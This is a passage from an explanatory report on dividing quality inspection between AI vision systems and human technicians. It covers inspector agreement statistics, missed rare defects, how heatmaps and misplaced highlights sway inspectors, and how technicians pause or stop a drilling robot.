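Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, tracked the eyes of 50 staff at an engine maintenance shop as they inspected photographs of 12 compressor blades before and after cleaning. The staff judged 86.8% of the clean blades correctly, but only 66.8% of the dirty ones. Inspectors were about one and a half times as fast as engineers and assembly workers, but not significantly more accurate. Years of experience, time spent on a blade and confidence didn't predict accuracy either. The participants were used to holding blades, not looking at photographs, which may have hidden some of the inspectors' skill. Even so, a plant should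 measure how many defects each inspector catches instead of relying on seniority or confidence.

These were used blades, so dirt is probably less of a problem on a production line, although oil, metal chips and sealant can hide defects there too. The test was easier than factory work in one respect, though, because eight of the 12 blades had defects, a far higher share than a production inspector would expect.

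### How plants measure agreement between inspectors

Plants often don't know the true condition of every part, so they test whether inspectors agree with themselves and with one another. Aust and Pons (2022), in *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis*, report results for 50 people who each inspected 26 blades twice. On average, they gave the same verdict both times on 82.5% of blades. All 50 agreed on only four blades. Agreement between two inspectors was 65.4%, well below the paper's minimum of 80%.

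Consistent inspectors can still be wrong. One participant gave the same verdict both times on all 26 blades, and 12 of those verdicts were wrong.

Simple percentages also look too good when defects are rare. Suppose two inspectors each reject two parts in 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the parts, although they haven't agreed on a single defect. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

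kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two inspectors who each reject 2% of parts at random would agree 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of the time. If their observed agreement is 96%, kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.96 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02, so they agree no more than chance would predict. For this reason, Quality Magazine warns that raw agreement can let an unreliable inspection system into production. Adjusted statistics don't fully solve the problem. *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses* questions even a version of kappa designed for rare findings, because nearly all the agreement still comes from carcasses with nothing wrong. It is more useful to give inspectors a set of parts with known defects and report catches and false rejects separately.

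High agreement between a technician and an AI system needs the same caution, since both may be missing the same defects.

### Four ways to divide the checking

Many checkpoints now use an AI model that inspects camera images and accepts or rejects each part. A technician can then review only the rejected parts, only those the model classified with low confidence, a random sample, or every part.

Suppose 10,000 parts arrive, 100 of them defective. The AI rejects 95 of the defective parts and 2% of the good ones, or 198. The technician rejects 80% of defective parts and 5% of good ones, whatever the AI decided. For the second option, assume the AI is uncertain about 300 parts. It would have accepted 200 of these, including two defective ones, and rejected 100, including five defective ones. The technician makes the final decision on rejected and uncertain parts. In the last two rows, a part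 passes only if the AI accepts it and so does any technician who inspects it.

| What the technician reviews | Parts reviewed | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 | 198 |
| The AI's rejects | 293 | 24.0 | 10 |
| Uncertain parts | 300 | 4.4 | 118 |
| 500 random accepted parts | 500 | 4.8 | 223 |
| Every part | 10,000 | 1.0 | 683 |

Having the technician review only the parts the AI rejects saves most of the good ones among them, which is why it appeals to plants with high scrap costs. But it can't catch an escape, because the defective parts the AI accepted never reach the technician. It can also create escapes, and in this example the technician wrongly releases 19 of the 95 defective parts the AI had caught. A real technician would probably look harder at a part the AI had flagged, so 19 may be too high. Requiring a gauge reading before anyone releases a rejected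 part would reduce the number further.

Reviewing the parts an AI is unsure about works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Sandia tried this with human inspectors, having a second inspector re-examine parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. The 2014 slides suggested that this might improve accuracy, but See found in the final analysis that it was neither effective nor efficient. An AI system's confidence could be a better guide than a person's, but the *SAFE* results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

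A random sample catches almost no individual escapes. There is a 77% chance that the 500 parts include none of the five defective ones. Sampling is more useful for estimating the escape rate. If the technician finds no defects in the 500 parts, the plant can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 0.75%, allowing for defects the technician misses, but that could still mean up to about 73 escapes. Sampling is much better at finding a persistent fault. If a worn bit made 5% of accepted parts defective, the technician would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in the first 50 parts checked.

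The sample has to be random to give an unbiased escape rate. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, based on work with automotive, aerospace and coating companies, in which AI labels every sample and people respond to alerts or call up results themselves. These spot checks let experienced people follow a hunch, but they can't give an unbiased escape rate because people tend to look where they expect trouble.

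Only reviewing every part catches most of the defects the AI misses, but it is slow. Sandia's inspectors took about a minute per part, so 10,000 parts would take about 167 hours. The result also depends on how the AI's and the technician's verdicts are combined. If the technician had the final say on every part, 20 defects would escape, four times as many as with the AI alone.

For most parts, a sensible compromise is probably for technicians to recheck rejected parts with a gauge and check a random sample of accepted ones. A plant could reserve full inspection for features whose failure would be dangerous.

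### The arithmetic of a second look

The single escape in the last row depends on the inspector catching 80% of the five defects that the AI misses out of 100. That assumption is often wrong. An inspector who shares the AI's blind spots might catch only 20% of those five, so four would escape.

An inspector can catch 80% of defects overall but only 20% of those the AI misses. Suppose that, out of 100 defects, the AI finds 95, and the inspector catches 79 of those and one of the other five. A plant that tested this inspector on ordinary defects would measure an 80% catch rate, multiply the two miss rates (5% × 20% = 1%), and conclude that 99% of defects are caught. The true figure would be 96%. To calculate it correctly, the plant needs the inspector's catch rate on the AI's misses, which it can measure with seeded defects chosen from earlier misses.

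Some evidence suggests that people and software have trouble with the same kinds of defect. Aust and Pons's *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) compared people with an image-processing program and a commercial AI prototype on engine blades. Both programs were much less accurate than people, at 48.8% against 76.2% on photographs of single blades and 47.4% against 63.8% on images from a probe inside an engine. Software has improved greatly since, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. But people and software both struggled with nicks and dents, which have little contrast in a photograph, and that overlap is more likely to last.

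In the same study, a 3D scanner that measured the blade's shape with projected light found every defect, while people who could hold and feel the blades found 84%. The scanner detected dents because a dent changes the blade's shape even when it barely shows in a picture. It took 55 seconds per blade, compared with 22 for a person, and the researchers didn't test how deposits on the edges affected its results.

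The most dependable way to make a second check independent is therefore to use a different sensor, such as a plug gauge or a fingertip for a drilled hole. Changing the lighting or cleaning the surface also helps. A technician who checks the AI's verdict by looking at the AI's own photograph adds little independence, because the camera angle, glare and dirt are the same.

Information can also make checks more independent. A technician who knows that the bit has drilled 300 holes has reason to suspect a burr that isn't visible in the image. Seeing the AI's verdict first can make the checks less independent by influencing the technician's judgement.

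Adding people helps if they judge separately and don't all have the same idea of what a defect looks like. The inspector who labelled the AI's training images may be a poor choice, since the AI learned that person's habits, including any mistakes. Running the same software again on the same image adds nothing. Both programs in the blade study gave identical answers the second time.

### Why inspectors miss rare defects

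When AI removes most defects, the remaining ones become very rare. In the example above, the technician would find five defective parts among the 9,707 the AI accepted, or one in about 1,900. At a minute per part, that is one every 32 hours of inspection.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, airport security and medicine, not from factories. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that readers found when half the cases did. They missed more in what they believed was their real work than in an obvious experiment, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the misses.

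According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because their criterion changes, not their sensitivity. They can still distinguish targets from other objects, but they want more evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, and this is often a reasonable trade because most suspicious marks are harmless when defects are rare, but it is a bad one if a single missed crack can bring down an aircraft.

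The effect may be weaker at a factory checkpoint. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and a technician rarely finds out so quickly. But *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* reports that many studies of industrial inspection found that inspectors' error rates changed with the quality of the incoming parts. An 80% catch rate measured on a test tray full of defects may therefore not hold on the line. If it fell to 60%, the technician would miss two of the five escapes instead of one, even with no shared blind spots.

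*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A plant could instead leave the AI's rejects among the parts the technician inspects. This would add 293 parts to the workload, but one in 100 of the parts inspected would then have a defect.

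When defects fall to around one in a million, See and colleagues consider people ineffective at detecting them. They recommend monitoring the process instead, for example with control charts.

### Defects that nobody can see afterwards

Some defects are impossible to find at a final checkpoint. Once a fastener is installed, it hides any roughness in the wall of its hole. When a robot drills through two stacked panels, a burr can form between them where no camera can reach. Matroid, which sells visual inspection software, acknowledges that no visual check can detect internal voids, porosity or layers separating beneath a coating, whatever the camera's resolution or the inspector's skill.

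Visual inspection can also miss defects beneath the surface. *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (Keller, 1989) investigated failures in missile systems and communication products after the usual inspection of solder joints for brightness, smoothness and similar features had proved neither effective nor efficient. Similarly, an ultrasonic scan can find a gap between two glued panels, but if the surfaces touch without sticking properly, the bond may look sound and still fail under load.

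Destructive tests reveal more, but a plant can use them on only a few items. If 1% of the vials in a batch of medicine are contaminated, a test of 20 vials has an 82% chance of finding none of them.

When nobody can fully verify the result of a process afterwards, quality engineers call it a special process and move the checks earlier. Before two panels are bonded, a technician confirms that the surfaces are clean. During curing, sensors record the temperature and pressure. These records need to come from independent sensors, not from the controller's own commands. The plant may also bond small test pieces alongside the panels and then pull the test pieces apart.

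For the fuselage panel, the technician has to gauge the hole and feel for a burr after the robot drills it and before the fastener goes in. If one robot drills and fastens in a single cycle, the plant needs to program a pause for the technician or add a probe that measures the hole before the robot continues.

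## How AI advice changes an inspector's judgement

A technician who gauges a drilled hole may already have seen an AI system's verdict on it. Automation bias can lead the technician to accept a wrong verdict, but the technician may also overrule a correct one. In the best factory experiment on this question, most errors came from overruling correct verdicts.

### The Siemens circuit-board experiment

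*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The researchers recruited 56 people from one shift, including quality engineers and team leaders. They dropped six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of almost 14 years' work experience. Each worker judged photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The time limit allowed about ten seconds per board, and workers typically took five.

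Every worker saw a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Everyone also saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, according to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues. The instructions explained that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas of the board where the AI detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in performance came from the heatmap.

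The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would score 50%. The last two rows of the table are averages per worker, calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
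| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right advice followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Defective boards approved (of 28) | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down. Nearly three-quarters of the workers who had the heatmap performed better than the AI did on its own.

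Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often when it was right, not because of automation bias. The AI was wrong about five of the 200 boards, and these workers corrected an average of 4.3 of those errors. But they also overruled 6.5% of the 195 correct outputs, which added almost 13 errors. They approved at least four of the 26 defective boards that the AI had flagged.

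The likely reason is that a score alone is hard to check. From a score of 62, a worker can tell that something is probably wrong with the board, but not what or where. A worker who searches for five seconds and finds nothing has to decide whether the AI was wrong or they missed a defect. Nobody had told these workers that the AI was right 97.5% of the time, and after years in the job they had good reason to trust their own judgement. With a heatmap, they could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing.

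This explanation is partly a guess, because the experiment did not record the workers' reasoning, but other evidence supports it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no factory expertise. Heatmaps improved these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the Siemens staff, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing where to look.

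### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

A simple inequality shows when an inspector who reviews an AI's verdicts reduces the total number of errors:

(1 − a) × r > a × w,

where a is the share of AI verdicts that are right, r is the share of wrong verdicts that the inspector overrules, and w is the share of right verdicts that the inspector overrules. At Siemens, a was 97.5%. Workers with only the score had an r of 86.4%, so they needed a w below about 2.2% to improve on the AI. Theirs was 6.5%. Workers with heatmaps needed a w below about 2.5% and achieved 1.4%.

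The AI in this experiment dates from 2021, and a current system should make fewer mistakes on the same boards. Wrongly overruling the AI would then matter more. If an AI is wrong about one board in 1,000, an inspector who catches all its errors must still overrule fewer than 0.1% of its correct verdicts to reduce the total number of errors. Because this calculation counts all errors equally, and passing a defective board can cost far more than rejecting a good one, it doesn't settle whether a plant should keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy.

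### What the Siemens experiment leaves open

No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the bare score helped or hurt the workers who saw it. Their 82% catch rate is close to what unaided inspectors achieve elsewhere, so the score may have made little difference. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) included a group without AI, although its 276 participants were looking for defects in video games. AI assistance improved their detection overall, especially when they also had detailed knowledge of the defects, but the AI's errors made their decisions worse.

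The figures for overruling wrong advice come from just five boards. The percentages imply that workers with only the score corrected 95 of 110 wrong verdicts, and workers with heatmaps corrected 126 of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but five boards can't represent all the ways an AI might fail. The evidence on overruling correct advice is much stronger because it covers 195 boards.

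Defects were also far more common than in normal production, at 14% of boards. Of the 29 boards that scored below 90, 26 were defective. If only one board in 1,000 were defective, only about one in 20 of the boards the same AI flagged would have a defect, and workers might start to dismiss low scores even with a heatmap. Senoner and colleagues argue that the high defect rate probably had little effect on their comparison because both groups saw the same boards. That is reasonable for the comparison, but the benefit could still be larger or smaller on a real production line.

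The paper lists EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI inspection software, as a present address for at least one author, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But the researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis, and their results held when they put the excluded workers back in.

### Highlights in the wrong place

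A heatmap that marks the wrong spot can harm an inspector's judgement. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this in two experiments on simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. In each experiment, 30 participants from a university pool in Dresden looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

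Before each picture, a message showed whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its verdicts and placing the boxes by hand. They set it to make no error in 70% of trials, miss a fault in 10%, and give a false alarm in another 10%. In the remaining 10%, it correctly reported a fault but the box marked a sound bar elsewhere in the mould.

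The first experiment used six types of fault. The second used only fractures, the hardest type to see. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions.

| What the AI did | Experiment 1, no boxes | Experiment 1, boxes | Experiment 2, no boxes | Experiment 2, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box on the fault | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
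| Missed the fault | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Gave a false alarm | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Correctly accepted the mould | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| All trials | 14.3 | 8.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |

Boxes reduced errors overall, and a box that correctly marked a fracture nearly eliminated them. In the second experiment, errors almost doubled when a box marked the wrong place. Apart from the totals, the smaller differences in the lower rows were not statistically significant.

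Eye tracking shows that this happened because participants searched less. In the second experiment, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 75% of trials without a box. The first experiment showed a smaller drop, from 86% to 76%. Participants varied widely, and only a few gave up searching almost completely.

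In these trials the AI correctly judged the mould faulty, so participants who simply agreed with it would have been right. Instead, they checked the misplaced box, saw sound chocolate and concluded that the AI was wrong. The box therefore led them to overrule a correct verdict, the same error that heatmaps reduced at Siemens. Something similar could happen at the drilled panel if a heatmap marked a smear of sealant beside hole 214. The technician might wipe it away, see clean metal and release the hole without noticing the burr on the other side of the rim.

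Müller and colleagues found that error rates were similar when the AI put its box in the wrong place (54.1%) and when it missed the fault (50.9%). The misplaced box cancelled the benefit of a correct warning.

The experimental conditions were harsher than those in most factories. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, and participants could not pick up a bar or take longer than five seconds. Real heatmaps are also messier than a red box. A technician with a gauge and more time would probably realise that some highlights were misplaced and correct their judgement.

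### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that people made fewer errors on average with highlights. Müller and colleagues also separated the results by whether the highlight was right, while Senoner and colleagues measured the overall effect of a heatmap that must have been right most of the time.

In the second chocolate experiment, correctly placed highlight boxes prevented about 31 missed faults per 100 faulty moulds, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. At those rates, boxes would prevent more missed faults than they caused as long as fewer than roughly 55% were misplaced, though people would probably start ignoring them well before that point.

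A plant should not rely on the average, because a real model's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. If its heatmap marks missing components perfectly but usually misses hairline cracks, inspectors may catch more defects in total while missing more cracks.

The studies are less consistent on whether highlights help people correct the AI's wrong verdicts. Heatmaps helped at Siemens, but boxes made no significant difference to missed faults or false alarms in the chocolate experiments. Senoner and colleagues also ran a medical version, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who had them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% for those who did not.

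The effect of AI advice may depend on how easily people can check it. A worker can compare a circuit board with a reference picture and see that a component is missing. But a faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous however long the radiologist looks at it, and the AI's opinion can then sway the decision.

Other medical evidence fits this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, a heatmap and a yes-or-no verdict together raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8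 when it was wrong. Inspectors who judge cosmetic scratches or ultrasonic scans may respond to AI advice more like these radiologists than like the workers at Siemens.

### Too many suggestions

Even trained testers can reject a correct suggestion if it comes with many wrong ones. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids* (2022), Selmaier, Kunz and colleagues studied the inspection of filters that sharpen medical X-ray images. Testers search a test image of each filter, about 15 million pixels in size, for defects that may be only two to eight pixels across.

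Seven trained testers assessed ten images with and without AI assistance. Unaided, they found 20 critical defects. In the assisted check, they reviewed only the 214 spots that the AI had marked, which included all 20 of those defects. They confirmed 17 spots as defects, three of them new, and rejected the other 197, including six that testers had called critical in the unaided check.

The researchers suggest decision fatigue as a possible cause. Only about one in nine of the marked spots was a defect according to the testers' combined verdicts, so the marks resembled the frequent false alarms that technicians learn to distrust. Nobody independently checked whether the six rejected spots were real defects, so the verdicts given without AI help could have been the wrong ones. The study had few testers and images, so it is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how often this happens.

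Testers found 17 defects by reviewing the AI's suggestions, fewer than they found unaided. The two checks together found 23, which is 15% more than the unaided check alone (the paper gives 13.4%). A plant that replaced its normal inspection with a review of the AI's suggestions could therefore have missed more defects, even though the AI had marked every defect that the testers found unaided.

This detector is also old, and the researchers developed it with 120 labelled images. A current detector would probably mark fewer harmless spots, but many of its suggestions would still be wrong where defects are rare.

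### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious way to reduce automation bias is to have inspectors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with laypeople judging legal cases, not with inspectors.

In one experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave correct advice in the first two cases and wrong advice in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who made their judgement before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first.

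The people who had judged first then saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them were right after seeing it, compared with 34.2% of the people who had seen the advice first. The difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern. After seeing the advice, about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong.

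In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. An inspector has to accept or reject a hole, so a checkpoint needs a way to resolve that doubt. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. For a drilled hole, a plug gauge would usually be quicker and more reliable.

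A technician with a measurement should also be harder to sway than a layperson weighing testimony, so the result is probably more relevant to visual judgements, such as whether a scratch is deep enough to matter. For these, an early judgement may lose most of its benefit if the system lets inspectors replace it after seeing the AI's verdict.

### Newer systems in 2025 and 2026

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI-guided inspection cell on a working production line at Silverline, a Turkish kitchen appliance maker. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal of a cooker hood. The software marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood.

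The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators reported less mental demand, and eye tracking recorded 82% fewer looks at the product.

Operators now look at the hoods much less, and whether that is good depends on how many defects the software misses. The software was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where backlit button icons resembled defects. The developers considered this acceptable because an operator checks every marked area, but that check can't catch defects the software fails to mark. Ünal and colleagues give no figure for defects that both the software and the operator missed, so it is unknown whether more or fewer defects now get through. Several operators were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI, which may be a healthy reaction.

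Language models can now add written explanations to heatmaps. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanatory graphics from seven scenarios, including a heatmap of a circuit board, with and without text written by a language model. With the text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. The researchers did not measure whether people made better decisions.

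Greater trust in AI advice helps only when the advice is right, and a fluent written explanation could make a misplaced heatmap more convincing. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 136 participants in which imperfect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. A plant that tests written explanations should therefore count the defects inspectors miss and the good parts they reject, instead of asking inspectors whether they like the text.

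### Choosing what the inspector sees

The evidence best supports showing inspectors where the AI suspects a defect, rather than only a score. This makes their judgement worse when the mark is in the wrong place, so a plant should first test the marks on parts with known defects and record how often they cover each type of defect. If the AI rejects a part but the marked area looks fine, the software should require the inspector to search the whole part or take a gauge reading before releasing it. This would address the mistake people made with the chocolate moulds, but it would add work when the AI raises a false alarm.

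A picture of a good part can help inspectors check the advice. Everyone in the Siemens experiment had one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the picture helped. A picture should work well for circuit boards, which are meant to be identical. For aircraft panels that normally vary from one unit to the next, it could make harmless differences look like defects.

For features whose failure would be dangerous, inspectors should probably judge the part before seeing the AI's verdict, and settle disagreements with a measurement or a second person. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The same record in a factory would show how often inspectors changed a right answer to a wrong one. The procedure takes longer, and on a line that allows five seconds per part,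 inspectors might enter anything as their first judgement just to see the AI's verdict.

Plants also need to limit the number of suggestions. If they can't find a threshold that keeps both false alarms and missed defects acceptably low, they should improve the detector or divide the review among more people.

Inspectors should also know how often the AI is right. The Siemens workers did not, and they might have overruled fewer correct verdicts if they had. But a single high accuracy figure could encourage inspectors to stop looking. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Separate figures for each type of defect would be more useful. If the AI recently caught 19 of 20 missing fasteners but only 12 of 20 hairline cracks, an inspector who knows this has a good reason to keep looking for cracks.

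## How technicians intervene when a robot leaves its normal range

When a gauge reading or an alarm suggests that a robot has left its normal range, the technician must decide how much to interfere. The mildest option is to let the robot continue but hold back the part, and the strongest is the emergency stop. The table lists the options for the drilling robot in order of strength. The times are rough assumptions for a technician already standing at the controls.

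| Intervention | What the technician must know | Time | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the part | Which parts are suspect | 1–5 minutes | The schedule |
| Slow the robot | Which speeds the process tolerates | A few seconds | The hole, if the bit rubs instead of cutting |
| Pause the robot | Where the robot is in its cycle | 2–5 seconds | Little between holes, more during one |
| Correct a step | What is wrong, and the right value | 1–10 minutes | The part, and later parts if the robot learns from the correction |
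| Take over by hand | How to drive the robot, and what else can move nearby | 5–30 minutes | The part, the tool, the technician |
| Emergency stop | That someone is in danger | 1–2 seconds | The part and the tool |

The emergency stop takes the least knowledge, so anyone on the floor can use it. Correcting a step takes much more knowledge. For example, if the robot has mistaken a smear of sealant for a reference mark, the technician has to find the real mark and enter its position correctly.

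Slowing the robot is usually harmless when it is moving through open air, but during a cut, a bit that advances too slowly rubs and heats the metal. A learned model may also behave differently at a speed missing from its training data.

Technicians may need a password to take control of a robot. Michigan State University describes a fatal accident in which workers needed a code to back the robot away with its teach pendant, the portable control unit for moving a robot by hand. The man who died was the only person on the shift who knew the code, so his colleagues had to wait for someone from another shift.

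### Stop categories, and why an emergency stop can ruin a part

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways for a machine to stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what they mean for a robot arm:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1** brakes the arm along its path with the power on, then cuts the power once it is still.
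- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on.

Universal Robots says the emergency stop on its robots is category 1. The robots use a category 0 stop for faults and for movements that break a safety limit, and a category 2 stop when a safeguard is triggered, such as when a person steps through a light curtain.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors able to move the arm. *Stop Category*, from the German sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, does accept it around people if any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot may then stand still under power while sensors keep detecting the person.

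An emergency stop protects people by halting the machine wherever it is, which for a drilling robot may be halfway through a fuselage panel. In a category 0 stop, a small sideways movement of the arm can snap the bit or leave the hole oval. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a drive in a category 0 stop coasts to a standstill, so the spindle may keep turning the bit in one place after the arm has stopped pushing it. A category 1 stop is gentler because the arm stays on its path, but it still leaves the bit in an unfinished hole. An interrupted bead of adhesive or a half-finished weld can be just as hard to repair.

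Controlled stops also make it easier to resume work. According to ABB's *What is a safety stop?*, they are the default for safety stops because they cause less wear and require fewer steps to restart production.

A technician should not hesitate to press the red emergency stop button when a person is in danger. But if that button is the only control within reach, a technician who suspects a bad hole has to risk damaging the panel being drilled to check it. An inexpensive second button that stops the robot after the current hole, with the bit clear of the metal, would avoid that risk.

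### Fitting the response in before the next hole

An intervention prevents damage only if

time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + robot's stopping time < time from alarm to damage.

Suppose a drilling robot takes 30 seconds per hole, 18 to move and position itself and 12 to clamp, drill and withdraw. A film of oil building up on the camera lens shifts the model's position estimate by another 0.03 millimetres with each hole. Holes may be up to 0.5 millimetres out of place, so hole 16 is acceptable at 0.48 and hole 17 will be a defect at 0.51. These numbers, and the response times below, are invented for the example.

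A separate probe measures each finished hole, and the alarm limit is 0.4 millimetres. Hole 14, at 0.42, would have set off the alarm, but an engineer tired of false alarms has set the software to average the last five holes without tightening the limit. The average is 0.39 at hole 15 and 0.42 at hole 16, so the alarm comes a minute late, with one gap between holes left before the first bad one.

The technician needs 3 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to work out whether the probe or the robot is wrong, 5 to decide and 2 to press pause. The robot takes another second to stop.

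| Seconds after hole 16 | Robot, if nobody intervenes | Technician who diagnoses first | Technician who pauses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Alarm sounds | Hears nothing yet | Hears nothing yet |
| 9 | Moving to hole 17 | Starts reading the screen | Reaches for the pause button |
| 12 | Still moving | Still diagnosing | Robot has stopped |
| 18 | Starts hole 17 | Still diagnosing | Inspecting the lens |
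| 48 | Starts hole 18 | Almost has the answer | Cleaning the lens |
| 57 | Working on hole 18 | Robot stops, perhaps with the bit in the panel | Preparing to restart |

The technician who diagnoses first is acting reasonably but loses two holes. If the alarm had come at hole 14, the same 51-second response would have fitted into the 72 seconds before hole 17.

A robot that pauses first will pause for many false alarms. The detector described earlier, whose alarms are false nine times in ten, would go off about every 23 minutes at this pace. If each pause lasted a minute, the robot would lose about 4% of its working time, which is probably worthwhile to avoid bad holes in a fuselage.

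Even pausing first leaves only 6 seconds to spare, enough to walk about eight metres. A technician at the far end of the panel would arrive too late, and one changing a bit on another robot would arrive even later. The controller should therefore not start a new hole while an alarm is open. The robot then waits with its bit clear of the panel, and the technician can take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart it.

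No technician can react fast enough to stop a drill bit that snags partway through a hole. A bit that turns 3,000 times a minute and advances 0.1 millimetres per turn moves 5 millimetres a second. If a technician hears it snag and hits the stop button 1.5 seconds later, the bit will have advanced another 7.5 millimetres, nearly the full thickness of an 8-millimetre stack of panels. Only an automatic torque limit can react in time, and engineers have to decide in advance whether it should stop the bit or withdraw it.

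Some processes give technicians far more time to respond. If a temperature sensor drifts early in a bonding cure that lasts hours, the technician can compare it with a second sensor and call an engineer. An automatic stop could be worse, because a half-cured bond may have to be scrapped.

Automatic stops also move the risk to the restart, because a technician who has cleared ten false stops in a shift may clear the eleventh without checking. Requiring a gauge reading from the last hole before the robot can restart would make it harder to skip the check.

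### Novices and experienced operators in the CSIRO study

Good timing doesn't guarantee a good intervention. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured the timing and quality of interventions separately in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced.

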